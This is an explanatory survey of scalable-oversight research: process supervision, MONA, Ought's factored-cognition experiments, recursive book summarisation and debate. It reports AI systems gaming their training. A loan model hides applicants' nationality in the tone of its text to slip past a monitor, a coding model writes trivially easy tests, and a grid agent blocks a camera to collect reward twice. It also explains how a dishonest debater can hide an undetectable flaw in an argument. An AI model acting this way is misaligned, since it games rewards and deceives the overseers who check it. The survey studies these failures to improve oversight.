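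Models now produce many of the judgements that people used to supply. *ScalePRM* (2025) used a model's own repeated checks to train a judge of individual steps, without human labels or correct answers. The judge scored 67.5 on a test of finding mistakes in mathematical solutions, slightly higher than a version trained with reference answers, which scored 66.4. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models rewarded only for a correct final verdict on a piece of work also became better at finding the first wrong step. The gains were smaller on agent tasks than in mathematics, because agents often fail by leaving something out, in which case there may be no wrong step to find.

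All this evidence is about accuracy. The safety argument for process supervision is that people should approve of how a model reaches its results, and better final answers don't show whether they would.

### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

Checking a model's steps is useful only if those steps led to its answer. A model may write out a sensible argument after settling on an answer for another reason, such as a hint from the user.

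In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this by splitting questions. Suppose a user asks whether Napoleon was unusually short and adds that he surely was. A separate model call receives only the question "How tall was Napoleon?", so the user's opinion can't influence its answer. A final call then combines the answers.

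They compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with writing the subquestions and answers in a single context. To test whether the final answer depended on the reasoning, they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and measured how much the answer changed. They also added misleading hints to the questions.

| Measure | Ordinary reasoning | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
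|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Effect of cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Effect of inserting mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with misleading hints, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Answering subquestions in separate contexts made the final answer depend more on the written steps and less on the hints, but lowered accuracy by about four points. Answering them in a single context didn't protect against hints, so the protection came from hiding information. The recursive models that Yang, Li and colleagues trained in 2026 benefited in the same way, since they couldn't copy a misleading value that was outside their context.

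Radhakrishnan and colleagues changed only the prompts, but training a model on the final result can teach it to get around the separation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) showed this with simulated loan applications. A Gemini model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the simulated data, the rewarded decision always matched nationality but matched cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

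After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model still used nationality but avoided the penalty by hiding it in the tone of the rewritten text. One applicant was a Welsh teacher whose expenses nearly equalled her income. The rewritten text praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio", but when the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it stressed that she had "very little disposable income". Someone reading either text alone would probably have seen nothing wrong.

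### Approving steps in advance

The rewriting step learned to hide nationality because it shared in the reward for the later decision. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose actions that maximise the current reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA maximises only

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

for an action a in situation s. Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer finds promising.

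With MONA, changing an applicant's nationality no longer affected the loan decision, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information. In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which bad programs could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests. In the third, an agent on a grid was rewarded for pushing a box into a hole, and it could collect the reward twice by blocking a camera with one box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the result, with the agent cheating 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA.

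The overseer must not base approval on the real outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval, the hidden nationality signals came back.

An agent trained with MONA misses strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because this loss outweighs today's risks. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering the user or writing a program that just prints the answers its tests expect. Each step therefore has to be small enough for someone to judge, and smaller steps require more judgements.

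A trained model could make those judgements instead. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the best learned overseer prevented all cheating, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. The trials were short, and the agent seemed to have learned too little rather than found a new way to cheat. Still, MONA has so far worked best when the overseer had a correct standard of good behaviour from the start.

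### Asking for small choices before the work starts

A person may save more time by deciding what they want before the work starts. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied this to people without software training who ask AI to build a website. The system turns a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" into a tree of topics, including user accounts and page layout. For each topic, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can answer "don't care" or "don't know". It revises the rest of the tree after each topic and finally writes a detailed specification.

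To measure success, the researchers had language models write specifications for 37 real websites and treated these as what the users wanted. Another language model played the users. Each method's score is the share of the requirements it captured.

| Model | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
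| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, compares the tree with ordinary conversation, which was Gemini's worst method. The gain over Gemini's coding tool was 19%. For Claude, the gain over the better alternative was only about 4%. The only test with a real user involved one person and ten cases, though scores rose as that person answered more questions.

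Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions by penalising it whenever a simulated user answered "don't care". This raised its average score from 0.527 to 0.536, and adding rewards based on the intended specification raised it to 0.559. The trained model also asked fewer questions. The "don't care" signal is easy to collect because it comes from the conversation itself, but it is a proxy, as thumbs-up ratings are. A model could avoid "don't care" answers by asking only about things people enjoy choosing, such as colours, and never mentioning how long the site keeps their data.

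Zhou and colleagues warn that the system may build on an early misunderstanding, and say it isn't meant for safety-critical work. The system also doesn't check whether the finished code follows the specification.

### Fewer judgements or less influence?

People can make fewer judgements and remain in control, so the number of judgements they make doesn't measure how much control they have. Someone who sets a thermostat once a day determines the temperature of the house with that one decision, while a programmer who approves 500 actions without reading them determines almost nothing.

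One way to distinguish them is to change a human judgement and see whether the result changes accordingly, much as Farquhar and colleagues changed only an applicant's nationality. In the website example, a developer could reverse the user's choice about who may see private recipes, rebuild the site and check who can see them. With iterated amplification, H could give more weight to noise in transit designs. If X's answers stay the same after further training, H′ or X no longer reflects H's judgement.

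Another way is to measure how often people correct the system's mistakes. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people who saw Sonnet's suggestions judged as many questions as people without help but corrected fewer of its mistakes, so they had less influence where it was most needed. A developer can run the same check on a working system by planting known mistakes among the items people review.

Both tests miss decisions that nobody asked a person about. A user might control every item on a list of choices while the model decides how to handle privacy on its own, because privacy was never on the list. A developer could find such gaps by asking users what they object to in the finished product, without giving them a list, and counting the objections that no earlier question covered.

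## Can people supervise the parts of a task they cannot judge whole?

In the 2018 experiments on iterated amplification, a short program stood in for the person, so the experiments did not test whether real people could do that job. Over the next three years, OpenAI and the non-profit research group Ought tested parts of the job with people. At Ought, people answered questions and checked arguments while each saw only a fragment of the material. At OpenAI, people who had not read the novels trained a model to summarise them. The OpenAI study was later and much larger, and it had the clearer result.

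### Summarising novels the supervisors had not read

Judging a summary of a novel normally means reading the novel. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) found that reading a book took more than 12 hours on average and writing a summary took over an hour more. They wanted to train a version of GPT-3 to write the summaries without asking anyone to read a whole book for each training example.

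A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group, which left about 20 summaries for the whole book. This process continued until one summary remained, which took four rounds for most books. At each level, the model also received summaries of earlier parts of the book as context.

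People worked on one point of this tree at a time. A labeller read either one passage or one set of joined summaries, then wrote a summary or compared summaries the model had written. The model first learned to imitate the written summaries, and the researchers then used the comparisons to train it with RLHF. They rewarded each summary only for its own quality, so the model could gain nothing by slanting a passage summary to make a later one look better. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, by contrast, a model learned to hide nationality in its rewritten text because it also received reward from a later step.

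Labellers judged each summary only against the text it summarised, whether or not that text was faithful to the book. If the joined summaries named the wrong murderer, a good summary of them had to repeat the error.

Training started at the lowest level because the upper levels need sensible summaries to work from. Labellers began with the opening passages of each book. Once the summaries of those passages looked reasonable, they added the one summary that combines them, and later worked on the whole tree. The researchers had no fixed rule for moving on and did so when they thought the model was good enough.

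Splitting the work saved a lot of human time. A label for a whole book would have taken more than 50 times as long as a label for one piece. A labeller needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 4 minutes to summarise it. A comparison took less than a third of that total, at 1.8 minutes, because labellers usually made three for every passage they read.

### How good were the book summaries?

People still had to read the books to find out whether the method had worked. Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the book website Goodreads, which were too new to be in the model's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries were better. Each book took 12 hours to read, so the reading alone took roughly 1,000 hours.

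Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but the model's average was well below the human average. Many summaries read like lists of events, and the labellers' most common complaint was that the model confused characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Even so, the model did better on non-fiction than on novels, and all six non-fiction books were among its eleven best.

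The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the model's work at any single level of the tree. Mistakes and omissions add up, even when each piece looks fine to the person checking it. If each round of summarising kept 80% of the important events, a labeller at any level would see a fairly good summary, but only 41% of the events would survive all four rounds. Rating only the pieces would therefore have overstated the quality of the whole-book summaries.

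Other mistakes came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for their hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. A labeller with the same passage could easily have approved that summary. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries could miss love or resentment that builds up through many small details, each too minor to belong in a chapter summary. More careful checking wouldn't help, because someone who sees only one chapter is right to leave out its small details.

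One small test suggests that much of this loss happens because nothing at the lower levels of the tree indicates which details will matter higher up. For each of 100 questions about books and film scripts, the researchers gave the model the question at every step and told it to help answer it. They judged that the results answered 29 correctly, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. But the model had to go through the whole text again for each question.

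Extra training on the upper levels, where mistakes accumulate, did not help as expected. A model trained only on the opening passages and the one summary that combines them did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers had no good explanation and couldn't rule out a bug. They found that labellers agreed less with each other when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so human judgement was least reliable near the top of the tree.

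Encouragingly, training on the first dozen or so pieces of each book carried over to the rest, but more human judgement at the top did not help. Wu and colleagues suggested letting labellers go back to the original text whenever the summaries were confusing, which might have stopped mistakes from building up. They left this for later because their model could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. Current models can take in a whole novel, so this limit no longer stands in the way.

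### Splitting the work among people

Three years before the book study, Ought had started on a harder problem, which was to have people split up the task as well as judge or write the pieces. In the book study, a program decided how to split it. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a version of HCH in which each person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can consult up to 100 fast copies of themselves. Ought wanted to know which questions still couldn't be answered this way.

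Ought tried a small version of this in late 2018, in seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten participants from OpenAI and similar organisations. They mostly worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admission test. Each participant saw one small piece of the problem and usually had 90 seconds either to answer it or to write smaller questions for others. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought concluded that the 90-second limit made people frantic and that limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters, would be better. It judged that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

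Around the same time, Derek Elkins, a programmer at Ought, showed that splitting a task causes no problem when every step follows a rule. Elkins evaluated two short expressions in a minimal programming language by asking and answering questions, and the software stored each step. From those two examples, it could evaluate every other expression in the language without further help. Reading comprehension has no such rules, so the stored answers to one question are of little use for the next.

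Ought also ran a relay experiment in which participants worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematics problems that people solve by writing programs. Each person worked for ten minutes, then left their notes and code for someone new. According to Ought, 98 people signed up and took 281 turns on 40 problems, solving four.

Participants solved four of the 40 problems, but the average problem got only seven ten-minute turns, or 70 minutes of work. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, and some of the participants couldn't have solved the problems at all. The longest relay passed through 41 people and never reached the answer, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes. Participants found it helpful to restate the problem simply, write tests for the parts, and list the next steps for whoever came after them.

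Each person in the relay had limited time but could read the original problem and everything written so far, if they were quick enough. The relay was therefore a weaker test of factored cognition than the reading sessions, in which people worked on pieces without seeing the rest of the problem.

### From splitting the work to splitting the evaluation

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. After a few experiments, the group realised that splitting any interesting task "requires extremely large trees of work". Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. And if an expert or a trained model can already give good answers, there is little point in rebuilding that ability out of small pieces, as long as somebody can tell which answers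 are good.

The last reason concerned training. A demonstration shows a model what to do but not how bad it is to do something slightly different. If the model can't copy the demonstration exactly, training it requires information about which of its imperfect attempts is better, and a judgement between two answers provides that information.

The new experiments were a game for three people. A judge had to decide what a critic thought of an album without reading the review. Two experts had read it and gave different answers, one honest and one meant to deceive. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask the experts up to six questions. Each question started a new game in which a different judge had to decide which expert's reply was honest, and this continued until a judge could decide without asking any questions. Neither expert could misquote the review, so judges could be sure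 only of the quotations.

In October 2019, Ought reported that it had not yet shown this to work reliably. The group had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but many of the strategies participants tried suited only music reviews and the rules of this game. The trees also grew too large again. One game ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 22 participants, and never produced an answer.

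To help games finish, Ought had the two experts agree on one line of questioning to pursue and accept each other's answers on everything else. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it shifts some of the burden from the judges to the honest expert, who has to pick the line of questioning that will expose the deception. With a real AI system, the developer wouldn't know which expert was honest.

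### Evaluating arguments one step at a time

For its last experiment with people, Ought (2020) dropped the questioning and fixed the arguments in advance. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* describes how an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert supported the claim with several subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

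Each participant judged a single step and saw neither the review nor the other steps. Some read a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others assumed all the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true. An argument passed only if every step passed.

Ought built 51 arguments, 49 of which received enough judgements at every step. It also tested two simpler versions, one with the claim alone and one with the claim and a few quotations. Participants made 2,722 judgements in all.

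| What participants judged | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The full argument, one step each | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The table's figure of only one false claim accepted out of 25 overstates how well the method works, because Ought chose the rule for combining people's ratings after seeing the data. It chose a different rule for each row to keep false acceptances low. The same tuning gave 55% accuracy and no false acceptances even in the first row, where participants were guessing. The last two rows differ by about one argument in each column. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people judge a claim better when they see quotations, but almost none that splitting the argument into steps helps further.

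The larger problem was that participants disagreed about single steps. Ought gave no overall rate of disagreement, but its plot of every rating for all 207 steps of the full arguments shows that ratings of the same step varied widely. Participants also tended to believe what they read. The average rating was above 50% for most steps, including steps that supported false claims.

Ought had expected to need several judges per step to correct occasional mistakes. Voting does this in MAKER, which solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi with model calls that were each right more than 99% of the time. But Ought's judges differed so much that the result depended on how their ratings were combined. The rule behind the last row of the table took almost the lowest rating each step received and required it to be above 23%. The average argument had about 32 ratings, and one very sceptical participant could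 cause it to be rejected. With the median rating for each step and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%.

A rule like this would work badly on longer arguments. The full arguments had 4.2 steps on average, and 10 of the 24 true ones passed. If every valid step has the same chance q of passing, independently of the others, then

q⁴·² = 10/24, so q ≈ 0.81

Ought hoped that arguments with five levels instead of two would eventually settle harder claims. With the same number of branches at each level, such an argument would have about 150 steps. If each valid step passed 81% of the time, almost no true claim would pass. For even half of them to pass, each valid step would have to pass 99.5% of the time, and false claims would still have to fail.

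The mistakes are much like those in the book study. Under one of the less strict rules, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they overlooked a missing piece of evidence. One false claim was that the reviewer of a film banned in China was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was actually excited about its artistic view of history. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation shows that something is absent.

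In another case, the quotations described a group of activists as "rich kids" and "slumming brats", and the claim was that they were in high school. The reviewer meant immature adults. Remarks scattered across the review made this clear, but the second expert could use only an extract of 200 characters, and no single extract showed it. Unlike the model that turned a dance into a marriage proposal, this expert had the context but couldn't convey it to the judge.

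Ought acknowledged other weaknesses. Its employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, and were told to pick claims that suited this kind of argument. Some participants judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to avoid this. Participants who judged a main claim from its subclaims could also read more text than those who judged it from quotations.

### Why Ought changed direction

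Ought (2020) says it wrapped up the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, although its January report had proposed trying larger arguments and rebuttals in the expert's own words. Evans (2020) shared that report on an online forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, where the researcher Wei Dai commented that the results did not seem very conclusive. Dai also asked what had happened to the programme and what this implied for methods that depend on splitting tasks, but got no reply.

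Ought never gave an explicit reason for stopping the experiments. Its *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), which introduced a forecasting tool called Elicit, comes closest. It calls factored cognition and factored evaluation "yet unproven" and says that spreading good reasoning widely will require machine learning, because "human work is too expensive". It does not say that the experiments had failed. Ought probably still believed in splitting tasks but no longer thought that paying people to act out the parts was the best way to develop the approach.

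In 2019 language models could not yet reliably replace people in breaking down questions. Ought trained GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, to split estimation questions such as how much all the world's beards weigh, but its predictions matched the human steps only 15% of the time. By September 2022 models had improved enough for Ought to release a software library and a tutorial for building programs out of many small calls to a language model. Ought's Elicit became a research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers and, according to Ought's *Updates*, later became an independent company.

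### People and current models

The closest recent counterpart to Ought's work is the 2026 experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which people corrected fewer of Gemini's mistakes when it split the questions into subtasks for them. One important difference is that these raters could see the whole question and the model's answers to most of the subtasks, whereas Ought's judges each saw only one step.

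People were too trusting in both experiments. Ought's participants rated most steps as likely to be true even when the claim was false, and the raters in the 2026 experiment mostly accepted the answers Gemini had already filled in. Breaking a task into pieces gives people less to read but doesn't make them more suspicious of it, and each piece can look reasonable by itself.

### What small trees can test

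Ought's experiments were too small for their failures to count heavily against factored cognition. The reading sessions used about 50 hours of people's time and the relay about 47, together less than three working weeks for one person. Most relay participants worked on only a few problems and had little chance to learn how to hand work over. Iterated amplification would use a model trained on many examples of splitting tasks, and would divide the work into far more pieces than any group of volunteers could handle. If the volunteers had succeeded anyway, that would have been strong evidence for factored cognition.

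Unlike Ought's experiments, the book study had trained labellers, quality checks and tens of thousands of judgements. Its task was also unusually easy to split, because every piece of the work is itself a summary and a program can divide the text. The study's success shows that people can train a model on a large task by supervising small pieces when those pieces are this uniform. Nobody in the study had to decide what the pieces should be, and that decision is most of the difficulty in a task like comparing two transit systems.

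Each of these tasks also had a person or tool that could judge the whole. The labellers could read the novel, Ought's experts had read the review, and the website for the mathematics puzzles could check an answer. Researchers need such a check to measure success, but it means the supervisors lacked time or information, not competence. Anyone who doubts a summary can check it by reading the novel for 12 hours, but no amount of reading will show whether a very capable AI system is safe to deploy.

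A stricter test would give one person as much time as the whole group used and compare the results. On the SAT questions, the single reader would easily have beaten the group, answering in ten minutes a question that took the group an hour or more. Splitting a task becomes useful when the whole is too long for one person, as with a training set of thousands of novels, or when no single person understands enough of it. To test the second case, researchers could take specialist questions that non-experts fail even with unlimited time and see whether a group of non-experts does better when each judges one step.

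## Which tasks cannot be split?

Failures by a few dozen volunteers don't show that a task is impossible to split. Christiano and colleagues argued that coordinating copies of a model should be easier than coordinating people. The copies can waste a great deal of effort, as long as the team's answer is slightly better than one copy's. They can work one after another, so a job that people can't do in parallel may still break into stages. Training gives every copy the same aim of solving the problem in front of it, so nobody has to manage office politics or conflicting preferences. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite these difficulties.

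### How little a split has to achieve

A list of smaller questions can help with a task even if it is inefficient and incomplete. For comparing two transit designs, Christiano and colleagues list questions about usefulness (which groups of riders each design serves badly, how much capacity the main bottlenecks have and how often the service will be unavailable) and about cost (the price of comparable projects, the disruption during construction and the interest on the city's debt). A final copy of X then compares the designs using the answers. The answers only have to leave this copy better informed than one that had to make a snap judgement.

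Small gains can build up over repeated rounds of amplification and distillation. If each round left the model 10% better after the losses in distillation, seven rounds would nearly double its performance and 25 would multiply it by more than ten. The model also doesn't have to split the task the way amplification did, and may learn a shortcut that solves the whole task at once.

The weak point is that the team has to meet this low standard in every round, on the subquestions as well as the main question. More answers don't always help. GPT-5.2, for example, did much worse on long mathematics problems when it chose how to split them. Without an outside score, a developer might not notice that a round had made the model slightly worse.

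### What an ideal tree could solve

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, shows how far splitting could go if every worker did a trivial job perfectly. The standard example is a quantified Boolean formula. This is a statement about variables that are each either true (1) or false (0), with "for all" or "there exists" in front of every variable. For example:

For all x, there exists y such that for all z: (x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z)

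To find out whether this is true, a person can ask one assistant about the case x = 0 and another about x = 1, and answer yes only if both say yes. Each of these assistants asks two more about y = 0 and y = 1, and answers yes if at least one says yes. The assistants at the next level do the same for z, but need both answers to be yes. Every variable now has a value, so the last assistants only have to evaluate the formula.

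| x | y | Formula when z = 0 | Formula when z = 1 | True for all z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | false | true | no |
| 0 | 1 | true | true | yes |
| 1 | 0 | true | true | yes |
| 1 | 1 | false | true | no |

When x is 0, y = 1 works, and when x is 1, y = 0 works, so the whole statement is true. The wildcard task in the 2018 experiments had the same structure, except that the program added the two answers together.

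Three variables give eight cases at the bottom of the tree, and n variables give 2ⁿ. With 64 variables, the tree has about 18 billion billion cases, but it is only 64 levels deep and nobody's job is much harder.

Computer scientists can translate any problem in a large class called PSPACE into a formula like this one. These are the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem (as n² or n³, for example). Finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves is typically one of them. An ideal tree of people could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE if it had exponentially many workers, everyone knew how to split the question, and nobody made a mistake.

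A trained model is not guaranteed to reach this limit. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can solve every formula of this kind. If they are right, no fast distilled model can either, however well it is trained.

Debate is a related method that avoids building the tree. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a human judge decides who wins. For the formula above, the debater who says it is true chooses y and the opponent chooses x and z. If the opponent chooses x = 1, the first debater replies with y = 0, and the judge checks a single case. A formula with 64 variables takes 64 moves and one check.

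The original debate paper showed how such a method could cover all of PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano later extended the result to NEXP, a class in which even the proof of an answer can be exponentially long, as they reported in *Debate update* (2020). Their extension lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent, which has no access to the later argument and so can't adjust its answers to fit. But both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. To determine that y = 0 is the right reply, a debater has to work out how every continuation ends, which is easy with one variable left but usually infeasible with 60.

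### Does splitting fail in practice?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that people are bad at splitting problems, and that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees knows this. He accepted that some problems split well, such as manufacturing on a production line. But developers who rely on splitting to make AI safe need all the important subproblems to split, and a single exception could ruin the result. If a project has 200 necessary subproblems and each independently has a 99% chance of splitting well, the chance that they all do is 13%, rising to 82% if each has a 99.9% chance.

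Wentworth gives contracts as one example. A business owner knows what a deal should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law would. People have had centuries and a strong financial incentive to fix this.

An engineer in the same discussion gave a reason why such problems persist. Ten people can design a better device than one person, but they have to explain things to each other constantly, until they all understand much of the same material. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear when someone realises users need something slightly different. Replacing the ten people with a hundred, who each have a tenth of the time, would wreck the project.

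The contract example is weaker evidence against iterated amplification than the device example. Copies of a model all have the same knowledge, unlike the lawyer and the owner, who are more like a model and the person supervising it. But copies that each see one part of a device could easily miss a solution that lies in another part, as the engineer's colleagues would.

An indivisible subproblem also does no harm if one worker can handle all of it. Ought's relay participants had ten minutes each, while a current model can read a whole novel at once, so many more subproblems are now small enough for one worker. This only partly answers Wentworth, because larger pieces are harder for a person to check, and splitting was supposed to make checking easier.

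Wei Dai objected that human organisations are a poor guide to how well identical copies would work together. In economists' models, much of the inefficiency in organisations comes from people having different interests. A manager may exaggerate what a department needs, for example, or an employee may take credit for a colleague's work. Dai argued that most of this inefficiency would vanish from the models if everyone wanted the same thing, as identical copies presumably would.

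Wentworth answered that even unselfish people who share a goal need to know which contributions led to success and what each resource is worth elsewhere. Prices provide some of this information. Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other to be honest, but spent hours every week negotiating rules about take-away food and meeting friends. They then agreed that everyone could do as they liked but had to pay the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. This greatly reduced the time they spent negotiating.

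Dai agreed that prices help, but pointed out that an ideal tree of copies has unlimited free labour for finding out the same information. Dai's main objection was that Wentworth hadn't explained why shared aims and free labour wouldn't be enough, though Dai was sceptical about HCH for other reasons.

Experiments with AI agents support part of each position. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents did much worse than a single agent at a crafting task. Agents have no careers to protect, so conflicting interests can't be the only cause of waste. But each team had to share one agent's budget, so the result is weak evidence about copies whose work doesn't count against a budget.

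Free labour can answer any question somebody asks. The housemates knew they had to measure infection risk, but nobody working on the laser may think to ask about the algorithm. A team could ask whether the two parts in each pair affect each other. For 1,000 parts, that means about 500,000 questions, and covering every group of three would take about 166 million. Copies could answer them, but someone has to combine the answers, and each layer of summaries can lose the important detail, as happened with the summaries of novels.

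Dai is probably right that companies make splitting tasks look harder than it would be for copies of a model, but it would still be difficult without politics. Rohin Shah added that developers could work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas an organisation has to train each person separately. Wentworth accepted this advantage and said testing it should be a high priority.

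### Arguments with a mistake that nobody can find

Even when a team can split a question, it may not be able to tell a good split from a bad one. Barnes and Christiano discovered this while testing debate with people. Their debaters knew physics and argued about questions such as how the water level changes when icebergs containing different things melt. The judges, hired online, knew much less. The researchers fixed several problems by changing the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument that was certainly wrong somewhere, although neither debater knew where.

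A simple version uses a coin in a sealed box. Suppose someone wants to defend the false claim that a bridge is safe. They make two claims:

- The coin shows heads.
- If the coin shows heads, the bridge is safe.

The claims "the coin shows heads" and "if the coin shows heads, the bridge is safe" together imply that the bridge is safe. If the bridge is actually unsafe, exactly one of the claims is false, but nobody can say which. If the coin shows heads, the second claim is false. If it shows tails, the first is false, and the second counts as true because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.

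The debater can then defend each claim in the same way, using more coins. This produces four claims, then eight, and 1,024 after ten rounds, with exactly one false claim in each round. Each of the 1,024 claims has a 99.9% chance of being true, and a judge who checks 50 of them has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong.

A real debater would use something less suspicious than a coin. Barnes and Christiano suggest a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and would be useful for defending the answer later. After enough rounds, the debater has either a true claim to defend or many false ones to build on.

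The honest debater knows that the bridge is unsafe, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. Even accurate probabilities for the steps don't show whether the whole argument is right. If each of 1,024 steps independently had a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong, the whole argument would have a 37% chance of being right. The steps in the bridge argument each have that same chance of being wrong, but the whole argument is certainly wrong.

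Barnes and Christiano believed they could build arguments like this for all the physics questions they were studying. Barnes later told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the researchers had made a number of these arguments and judged by eye that they worked, but hadn't shown this robustly in experiments.

Iterated amplification has the same weakness as debate, even without a dishonest debater. If the human splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, the resulting tree of subquestions can produce a confident wrong answer. According to the discussion below *Debate update*, it may be impossible to tell that answer from a good one without expanding the whole tree.

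Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single mistake, or robust enough that it would take many mistakes to make it wrong. With debaters of realistic ability, the class of problems that debate can solve in theory shrinks from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, which roughly contains the problems whose answers have a short, easily checked proof. For those problems, the debaters could simply write out the whole proof and let a trained model check it.

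This also makes it hard for people to use what a model has learned from experience. In the interview with Filan, Barnes described a model that trusts a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. The model could split its case into "it worked on the first half of the data" and "it worked on the second half", then split each half again. But a model doesn't remember every example, so if the rule had worked badly, no debater could say which half contained the failures. Experienced doctors have a similar difficulty when they sense that a patient is seriously ill but can't list the signs.

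### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed who has to find the mistake. One AI system, the prover, makes an argument. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim under debate.
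2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats with that as the new claim.
5. When a claim is simple enough, a person judges it.

Apart from a starting reward, the prover's reward in each round is a weight times

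a · (v − p)

where p is the estimator's probability for the current claim. The prover sets a to 1 to call p too low, −1 to call it too high and 0 to accept it. In the last round, v is the person's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, the computer draws answers to the subclaims from the estimator's own probabilities, and v is what those answers imply about the claim. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. An estimator that changes its story between rounds therefore pays for it, if the prover notices in which direction.

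Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system knows which. In ordinary debate, the opponent has to choose one to attack and will miss the mistake nine times out of ten. In a debate between a prover and an estimator, the estimator can give each subclaim 90% and add that they can't all be true. If the prover chooses one and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. That averages to zero, so the prover gains nothing by hiding a mistake that it can't find itself.

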